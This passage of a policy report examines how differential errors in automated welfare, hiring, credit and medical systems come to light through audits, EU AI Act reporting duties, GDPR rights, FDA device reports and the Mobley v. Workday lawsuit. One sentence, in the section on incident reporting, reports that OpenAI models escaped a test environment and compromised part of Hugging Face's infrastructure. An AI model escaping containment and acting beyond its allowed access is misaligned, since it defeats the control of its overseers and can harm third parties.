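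The parents experienced the group-wide stops and the huge repayment demands directly, and their complaints exposed both. They could not have seen the citizenship indicator inside the model. It took a regulator with access to the system to establish how the tax authority had used the indicator, and the parliamentary inquiry of 2020 left that subject out of its investigation.

### How long the admissions took

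| | Robodebt | Michigan | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rule | Fixed rules | Machine learning for some checks; officials' decisions for group-wide stops |
| Official finding of discrimination against a protected group | No | No | Yes, by nationality |
| Early complaints | Late 2016 | From about late 2013 | December 2013 |
| Official reply | 2017: the Ombudsman found it lawful | 2016: nothing wrong with the system | September 2017: no evidence of unnecessary suffering |
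| Source of the decisive evidence | Solicitor-General's advice; later the Royal Commission | Auditor General, then the state's own review | Ombudsman, advisory committee and data protection authority |
| Official admission | November 2019 | December 2016 | November 2019 |
| Delay from complaints to admission | About 3 years | About 3 years | About 6 years |
| People affected | 433,000 to over 500,000 | About 40,000 | Tens of thousands |

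The length of these delays depends on which events count as the complaint and the admission. Robodebt's delay is about five years if it is measured from the legal warning of 2014. In Michigan, the agency stopped the automatic decisions more than a year before the state admitted how many were wrong. But it kept collecting old debts, and one claimant in the *Cahoo* case lost wages and tax refunds until July 2016.

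Ombudsmen in Australia and the Netherlands both investigated in 2017, but neither investigation stopped the harm. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman. The Dutch Ombudsman got the essential facts right about 232 families, but ministers assumed that no others were affected. An investigator therefore needs reliable evidence and enough cases that an agency cannot call them exceptions.

Correcting individual cases can also hide the pattern. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, a claimant, in December 2014, and he protested in time. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its decision "null and void" that September and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). If he had not also sued on behalf of others, his case would have looked like a single corrected mistake.

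### Tests of welfare algorithms in Sweden and Amsterdam

Some journalists now test fraud-scoring models directly, without waiting for a scandal. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The agency had used machine learning to decide which parents to investigate when they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Parents could not easily complain about their scores because they did not know them.

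The agency refused to share details of the model, saying that they could help fraudsters. The journalists instead obtained data from another public body, the inspectorate that oversees social insurance. The data covered about 6,000 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected about 5,000 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,000 or so at random. The random group was essential to the test, because the most important measure for a fraud detector is:

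false alarm rate = honest claimants flagged ÷ all honest claimants

Investigating the people a model flagged shows how many of them made no mistakes, but not how many people who made no mistakes weren't flagged. A random sample makes it possible to estimate that number. If 10,000 women have claimed and random checks find no mistakes in 90% of women's claims, about 9,000 of the women made no mistakes. If the model flagged 450 of those 9,000, its false alarm rate for women is about 5%, and the journalists could compare it with the rate for men.

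They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The agency rejected the conclusion that its system was discriminatory. The data were seven years old by then, so they are weak evidence about later versions of the model, but much better evidence that the agency could have run the same test in 2018.

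Amsterdam gave journalists far more access to Smart Check, a model the city had built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported on it in June 2025. Its developers tried to avoid repeating the childcare benefits affair. They used 15 characteristics of each applicant, left out nationality, gender and age, and tested the model for bias. It still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap in their tests had largely disappeared.

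In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, reversing its earlier bias. Chance may explain part of the reversal, because some groups in a trial of that size are small. But the model also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems, and the city abandoned it that year. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project before the trial began.

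Amsterdam found these faults itself, before it used the model routinely, and then let outsiders publish them. No law required it to be so open. Other cities may have concluded from the critical coverage that openness is risky, even though Amsterdam spared its residents a system that did not work.

### What investigators need

To measure how error rates differ between groups, an investigator needs either the model or records of its decisions, along with the correct outcomes and each person's group, but few get all of these.

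Freedom of information requests are often the cheapest way to investigate. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the Detroit Free Press used one to obtain records of a fault in the transfer of data into MiDAS, which meant the software often accused people without all the information it needed. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal analysis that Britain's welfare department had released after a similar request. The department had found that a machine learning program for detecting benefit fraud selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. Like the deployer of the police face search software, the department had measured these differences but not announced them.

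The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions of a model that the country's family benefits agency used to score claimants. With the code, the group could change a fictional household's circumstances and see how its score changed, and it found that a low income increased the score. Working out how many honest families the agency investigated also requires records of real decisions.

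Volunteers can supply some of those records when an agency will not. The Sugar Law Center's list did this in Michigan, and Mozilla's collection of reports did it for YouTube recommendations. But people who contact a law centre are not a random sample of claimants, so their cases can show that an error recurs but not how often.

Official inquiries can demand documents that nobody would release voluntarily. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission used that power to uncover the 2014 legal advice and the deception around it, but the government that set up the commission took office only in 2022, after the program had ended. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends changes that would give investigators some of this material earlier, including a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms behind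 automated decisions. It also recommends that the tribunal that hears benefit appeals publish significant first-instance decisions, so that claimants could learn of arguments that had succeeded for others with the same problem.

Private companies are harder to investigate because freedom of information laws generally do not cover them. Court-ordered disclosure in a lawsuit may be the only way to see a company's records, except in fields such as US mortgage lending, where data on applicants are public.

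### Errors that never become scandals

Known scandals cannot show how many similar errors remain hidden. If investigators have exposed ten faulty systems, the total could be twelve or a thousand, and the ten cases would look the same either way. The exposed cases also tend to have features that make them easier to discover.

All three government programs sent people demands for money. A false demand is hard to ignore, gives the recipient a document to take to a lawyer, and leaves a record that an auditor can count. The patients whom the American care-management algorithm scored too low received no such document. Errors that quietly withhold help therefore probably make up a smaller share of known scandals than of all errors. The same is probably true of errors by private companies and by small public bodies that no national newspaper covers.

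Most people who receive a demand may still not challenge it. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, and the agency reviewed another 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so only about 7% of the total had gone to appeal. The agency reversed roughly 70% of the unappealed findings, or about 44,000, so the lack of an appeal did not mean that a finding was correct.

Auditing a random sample of systems, including those that have attracted no complaints, would give a better estimate of hidden errors. Within each system, the auditor could also check a random sample of decisions, as the Swedish agency did in 2017. Journalists cannot easily do this because they have to choose subjects likely to produce a story, and most have no power to enter an agency that refuses. A regulator could be given that power, but it would spend much of its time on systems that turn out to work well.

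## Legal duties to report incidents and legal rights to complain

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can demand documents and tests from companies, and companies must report some failures unprompted. Most of these rules cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Differential errors in such systems can deprive people of a job or loan, or harm their health. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed many of the high-risk duties, so people can currently use only parts of the procedure.

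### From monitoring to complaint

The procedure starts with the provider, which under Article 72 must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers can supply this data, but the provider's duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces. A company that sells face search software to the police may therefore never learn how often the software returns the wrong person.

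A provider that wants to compare groups also needs to know who belongs to them, and EU law restricts the use of data on race, health or religion. The Act has an exception for finding and correcting bias. In 2026 legislators extended it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category, according to the text of the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies may use sensitive data for this purpose only if anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The extension does not require them to look for bias.

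Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. The time limit runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives the limits.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
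|---|---|
| A widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries) | 2 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate and take corrective action, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities.

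Under Article 77, these bodies can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has broken the law, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. The power to request a test could be the most useful one for finding a differential error, because a tester can run similar cases from different groups and compare the results.

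Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the system did not affect them. A trade union or charity could therefore collect its members' experiences and submit them. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle complainants to a ruling or compensation. If a chatbot's maker also developed the model behind it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally handles the complaint and can decide whether to investigate.

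Article 86 applies when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are entitled to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### When discrimination is a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and so covers illegal discrimination. The examples in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds. The British police's face search software would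 seem to fit the last example if an EU police force used it.

But the Commission would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). It wants to spare authorities reports that call for no action, but it also wants early warning of harmful patterns. These aims conflict for small groups, because an error that affects only wheelchair users may never reach a large scale, however badly it affects them.

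The time limit also depends on awareness, which the Commission does not define in the draft. Suppose 40 employers use the same program to screen job applications. The program wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants under 50 and 20% of those aged 50 or over. Each employer has 100 suitable applicants in the younger group and 20 in the older one, and later checks every rejection by hand.

| | Wrongly rejected, under 50 | Wrongly rejected, 50 and over |
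|---|---|---|
| A typical employer | 10 of 100 | 4 of 20 |
| All 40 employers | 400 of 4,000 | 160 of 800 |

An employer that saw only its own four wrongful rejections would not be alarmed. Even if the program's error rate for older applicants were only 10%, an employer would find four or more wrongful rejections among 20 people about 13% of the time. The combined figures leave no reasonable doubt, but nobody sees them unless the provider collects the employers' records. If the provider does this and recognises the problem on 1 March, it must report it by 16 March. A provider that never combines the records can say that it was never aware of an incident.

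A provider that has found the gap in error rates may still deny that it knows of a breach, because such a gap is not automatically illegal. EU law allows some practices that put a group at a disadvantage if they are adequately justified. The provider must report once it believes its system is reasonably likely to have caused the incident, but the Act sets no similar standard for how sure it must be that the gap is unlawful.

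The Commission's draft describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to match the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. If the provider has stated only an overall accuracy, the system can match that figure while making far more errors for a small group. Such a failure is much easier to establish when the provider has documented accuracy for each group, so providers have a clear incentive to document less. A vague document is not a complete defence, however, because the Commission also counts individual misclassifications as incidents or malfunctions.

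The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission took comments on its draft until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version had been issued by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Makers of AI medical devices need to report only rights breaches under Article 73, since other rules cover injuries, but the unfinished draft has only dots in brackets where it should give an example of such a report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism that the Act's definition of a serious incident was too vague to build a reporting procedure on.

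### What applies in December 2026

The amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, what requirements those systems must meet, and most duties of their providers and deployers. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The articles on monitoring, incident reports, complaints and explanations are in other parts of the Act and still start on the general date of 2 August 2026.

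| Duty or right | Formal starting date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider examines its data for bias and keeps technical documents | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Deployer passes serious incidents on to the provider and authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Deployer tells people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | December 2027 | Not yet in force |
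| Provider monitors its system and reports serious incidents (72, 73) | August 2026 | Existing systems appear to be exempt |
| Equality and rights bodies obtain documents (77) | August 2026 | In force, but companies need not yet keep most of the documents |
| Anyone complains (85) | August 2026 | In force for breaches of rules that already apply |
| Affected person obtains an explanation (86) | August 2026 | Existing systems appear to be exempt |

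Whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet is disputable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, treats both as applicable since 2 August to certain products, such as AI medical devices. The starting dates support this reading, but the articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are not yet in force. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before those rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and every system in use today was on the market before then. A provider could therefore make a fairly strong argument that it does not have to report anything yet.

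Under the amending law, a provider may go on selling a system after the delayed starting date without meeting the new duties, as long as at least one unit was lawfully on the market before that date and the design stays the same. A hiring program from 2025 could therefore remain exempt for years. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A job applicant who suspects a screening program of discrimination can therefore complain under Article 85 today, but will struggle to name a provision the provider has broken. Complaints about banned practices are more promising. For example, an employee whose employer uses software to read emotions at work can cite a ban that has applied since February 2025. The employee also needs a regulator to write to. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but a year later the Future of Privacy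 Forum found that only a few, including Italy and Ireland, had notified the Commission of a contact point.

One reporting duty already applies in full. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Unlike that intrusion, a hiring program's unequal errors accumulate over thousands of ordinary decisions, so no single day stands out as the date of an incident.

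### Access to personal data and explanations of credit decisions

While the AI Act's duties are on hold, people can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. They can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and it must normally reply within a month. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, they can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

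Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this right more useful. In 2023 the court decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency that calculates the score must then follow the rules, even if it was the lender that refused the loan. In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an agency must explain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy.

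The court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the company had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If it considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's right.

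Such an explanation can be a clue to a differential error. Suppose a credit agency tells an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for five more years. If recent immigrants move more often than other people, a journalist or an equality body has a reason to check whether the score disadvantages them. The applicant cannot check this herself because she has a right only to her own data.

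People can pool the records they receive. In 2018 the campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their records from Germany's best-known credit agency and donate them for analysis. Records from volunteers can reveal a suspicious pattern but not an error rate, and these records also do not show who would have repaid a loan.

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions, so an organisation can argue that it does not apply when an official or manager genuinely makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill this gap, because it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a person makes them. But a deployer need only explain the individual decision, not how often the system is wrong about people like the applicant. Applicants must also know that a system was involved before they can ask for an explanation, and the deployer's duty to tell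 them does not begin until December 2027.

### Reports on AI medical devices in the United States

Medical device reports in the United States give some idea of what compulsory reporting can reveal. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

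*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports in this database about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. The most common contributor, in 82% of the reports, was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but those mistakes were about four times as likely as device faults to have caused harm.

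Reports on medical devices with AI functions contain useful information about safety, but many have too little detail to show what went wrong. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 of these reports. They judged that AI might have contributed to the safety problem in 108 (25%), and they could not tell in another 148 (34%).

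The number of reports about a device is also a poor measure of its safety. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues linked 823 devices to a total of 943 reports, and over 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Almost all the other devices had no reports. As with AI scribes, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is accurate. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system is poorly suited to problems particular to AI, such as a model becoming less accurate when its patient population changes.

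Unequal accuracy is especially hard to detect this way. Suppose a program that examines photographs of moles misses 10% of skin cancers in patients with light skin and 30% in patients with dark skin. Doctors know that the program misses some cancers, so one who discovers a missed case months later has no particular reason to call it a malfunction. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications, including the claims on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. Under these rules, as under the EU's draft guidance, a label that states only average accuracy makes it harder to argue that the program has failed.

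Recording each patient's race on the form would help only a little, because the FDA would still not know how many people with cancer in each group the program had examined. The FDA warns that the reports it receives cannot be used to establish how often a problem occurs. Reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination were far more informative, because doctors could recognise the illness in a single patient and the government could compare the number of reports with vaccination figures.

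### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Some policy researchers nevertheless want a similar system for AI in general. Gailmard, Spence and Ho (2025) argue in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* that governments need reports from real use because tests before release cannot anticipate every harm. They think governments could start with a small system and expand it without a large new agency. They add that the reports would show legislators where existing laws are adequate, which should appeal to people who fear too much regulation as well as to those who want more.

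*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor convened, also recommends adverse event reporting. They favoured compulsory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, starting with a narrow list of harms. They expected that existing agencies could handle many of the problems that emerged. California enacted a narrow version in September 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must now report "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. This requirement does not cover a recruitment program that rejects older applicants more often than younger ones.

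Opponents object to the burden of reporting. A bank in the EU may have to report a single failure under separate rules on AI, financial technology, cybersecurity and data breaches. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), asked for a single entry point that would include AI incidents. This request is sensible, and affected people would lose nothing as long as equality bodies also received the reports. Reporting also burdens regulators. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and spending five minutes reading each would take about 100 full-time staff.

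With so many reports, most would be of little use. Regulators could accept only reports of grave or large-scale incidents, as the Commission proposes, but they would then miss minor complaints that together could reveal a pattern. For differential errors, regular totals would work better than reports of single events. Every six months, for instance, the provider of a hiring program could give the regulator the number of applicants, rejections, complaints and confirmed errors in each group. Drug companies already send regulators periodic safety summaries as well as urgent reports. Providers would need data on their applicants' characteristics, but the regulator would have the denominators missing from both MAUDE and incident databases.

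Liability is harder to deal with. A company that reports a performance gap between groups provides evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. If the duty to report begins only when the company becomes aware of a problem, the company also has a reason not to look for one. Legislators can reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under US rules, a manufacturer's report on a medical device is not in itself an admission that the device caused harm. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA and often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

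Aviation is a poor model for confidentiality. Many of the pilots' reports concern near misses, so keeping them confidential rarely deprives an injured person of evidence. But an applicant whom a program has wrongly rejected may be able to prove discrimination only with the provider's own figures. Legislators could reduce fines for companies that report promptly and still allow applicants to use the figures in court.

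## How discrimination lawsuits bring errors to light

In the United States, a person who suspects discrimination can sue and ask a judge to order the other side to hand over its records, in a stage of the lawsuit called discovery. The best-known attempt to use discovery on AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a jobseeker, filed the suit in February 2023 against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Workday denies any discrimination, and no court has found its tools discriminatory. More than 15,000 people have since joined Mobley's claim of age discrimination, but Workday says his side still has no data on applicants' ages.

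### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Mobley does not have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him, because US law also restricts disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that did not need them. A claimant must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

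Federal guidelines of 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the first step, known as the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = group's pass rate ÷ pass rate of the most successful group

An impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Suppose a screening program passes 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%). The impact ratio is 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70, which is below the threshold.

The ratio takes no account of chance, so experts add a significance test:

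z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p is the pass rate for everyone (27.4%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. The result, z, is about 3.4. If the program passed men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would occur about once in 1,500 tests. Courts usually start to take a gap seriously when z reaches 2 or 3.

The two tests can disagree, as these invented results illustrate.

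| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | 3.4 | Large gap, very unlikely to be chance |
| 30 of 100 | 8 of 40 | 0.67 | 1.2 | Large gap, but it could be chance |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 29,000 of 100,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 | Real but small gap |
| 960 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.94 | 5.3 | Satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women fail 2.5 times as often |

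An employer can dispute the figures or defend the practice. To defend it in a race or sex case, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm, if the employer refused to adopt it. In an age case, the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age, although experts can calculate the same ratio for age groups.

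An impact ratio compares pass rates, not error rates. If 30% of the men and 21% of the women were suitable for the job, a program that made no mistakes would also produce a ratio of 0.70. A low ratio is a reason to ask whether the program wrongly rejects suitable women, and the answer usually emerges when the employer presents its defence.

### From one man's rejections to a legal claim

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts his allegations that one job closely resembled the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard, and that on another occasion he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received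 a rejection less than an hour later.

Most job applications fail, so even a hundred rejections are not conclusive. Citing a Workday witness, the applicants said the software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, with more than 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. Someone with only a 3% chance each time, perhaps because of a gap in their CV, would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. Mobley's record is unusual, but he cannot tell from it whether software, employers or his own CV was responsible.

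The rejection at night is better evidence that a machine was involved, though not necessarily an AI model. The machine could have applied a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting everyone without a certain licence.

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case before the two sides exchanged evidence. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes such a motion as a legal "So what?", because the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint but let Mobley try again, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He added details of his applications, and in July she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact. The number, range and timing of the rejections, together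 with his allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

Workday had also argued that discrimination law covers employers and not their software suppliers. Lin replied that the law also covers an employer's agents, and that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate the screening of applicants to its software. She gave the hypothetical example of a supplier that secretly builds a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be. But a company that sells a spreadsheet is not liable if an employer uses it to remove every applicant over 40.

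This ruling could make differential errors easier to find, because the provider's software handles applications to thousands of employers. But Mobley's lawyers have struggled to obtain the combined records.

### Notifying other applicants

In February 2025 Mobley asked to turn his age claim into a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Lin agreed on 16 May 2025. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the collective as people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

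One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the lawyers to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. At this stage, she required only substantial allegations that the applicants had all faced the same AI system, not proof of discrimination. Her decision mainly allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants.

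Workday objected that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that in late July 2025 she refused to exclude people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a company Workday bought after the lawsuit began. The court approved the notice plan in December, and applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

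People can learn from a court notice that software may have judged them, which many would never have suspected. But the records of the 15,000 people who responded cannot alone show that the software is biased, because they include no applicants under 40 for comparison.

Workday now wants the court to break up the collective. In filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. Some may have applied only to employers that had switched the AI features off. Applicants can't check this themselves, but Workday told the court in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer consented.

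### Who has the records

Discovery has given the applicants much less than they asked for.

| What the applicants requested | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data on group membership that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias | Refused, May 2025 | Workday told the court that no such data existed |
| Data from Workday's bias tests | Refused, May 2026 | Attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice |
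| Employers' records of their applicants | Refused, May 2026; upheld in July | The records belong to the employers |
| Workday's reports to the US government about its own workforce and hiring | Granted, May 2026 | Workday uses the same tools itself, so the reports may show what it knew |

The first decision comes from the court's *Discovery Order* (2025). The others show why it matters who does the testing and who keeps the data.

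Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for its bias tests and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The applicants suing Workday argued that it could not advertise the tests and then withhold them, but the judge decided that mentioning the tests outside court did not end the privilege. A provider can therefore tell customers in its public documentation that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people suing it.

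The ruling also gives companies an incentive to keep test results from their engineers. The tests qualified for protection partly because they were done for legal advice rather than business use. A company that gave the results to its engineers to improve the product might have a weaker claim to secrecy. Maatman and colleagues, who work at the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies that use AI in hiring to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. The best argument for privilege is that without it some companies would not test at all, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But results that stay with the lawyers don't help an employer choosing software or a rejected applicant.

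The applicants have also had trouble getting the employers' records, which Workday hosts on its servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court decided these records were not in Workday's possession, because Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing the password-protected accounts that hold them. The applicants can demand records from employers one at a time, but some employers have told them to ask Workday instead.

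The workforce reports are a modest substitute. The standard annual report counts a company's employees by race, sex and type of job, but it does not count rejected applicants or record age.

### What an expert would need to compare

Workday, the applicants' opponent in the lawsuit, says their expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far do not include it. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on what had caused any disparity. The missing ages do not necessarily defeat the claim, since an expert could estimate them from graduation dates, as Lin suggested in 2025.

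Even if the expert knew every applicant's age, they could not simply calculate one impact ratio from all the applications, because older and younger people may apply to different employers. In the following invented example, most younger applicants apply to an employer that accepts half of its applicants, and most older applicants apply to one that accepts a tenth.

| | Under 40 who pass | 40 and over who pass | Impact ratio |
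|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

The combined ratio of 0.43 suggests severe age bias, even though each employer passes older and younger applicants at the same rate. Workday argues that its responsibility could only be judged job by job. The example supports comparing applicants for similar jobs. It doesn't justify abandoning a group case, because an expert can make thousands of these comparisons and combine the results. Lin similarly wrote in 2025 that differences between employers do not prevent applicants from using statistics to prove an overall effect.

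The expert must also separate the effect of the software from the preferences of recruiters. Each employer chooses whether to switch the disputed features on, so the expert can compare employers that use them with otherwise similar employers that don't. If the impact ratio for older applicants were 0.95 with the features off and 0.70 with them on, the software would be the likely cause. If the ratio were 0.70 in both groups, the cause would probably lie elsewhere.

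Workday makes a rough version of this comparison in its own favour, saying that the applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have plenty to report from both kinds of employer, and without younger applicants to compare them with, their accounts can't show whether age made a difference. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched the features on would be better still, since employers that choose to use AI may differ from the others in other ways.

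A tool can disadvantage a group without using or identifying characteristics such as race, age or disability. This weakens Workday's further defence that it does not train its recruiting tools to do either. The American care-management algorithm did not use race, but it still underestimated how ill Black patients were. A CV can indicate age through graduation dates and race through the college attended, and Mobley's lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

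In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to approve nationwide class actions alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says would include millions of people. She will hear that request and Workday's challenge to the age collective on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on both, each of the 15,000 people who joined the collective would have to sue alone, and few could afford to hire experts and fight over records.

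### The federal retreat from disparate impact

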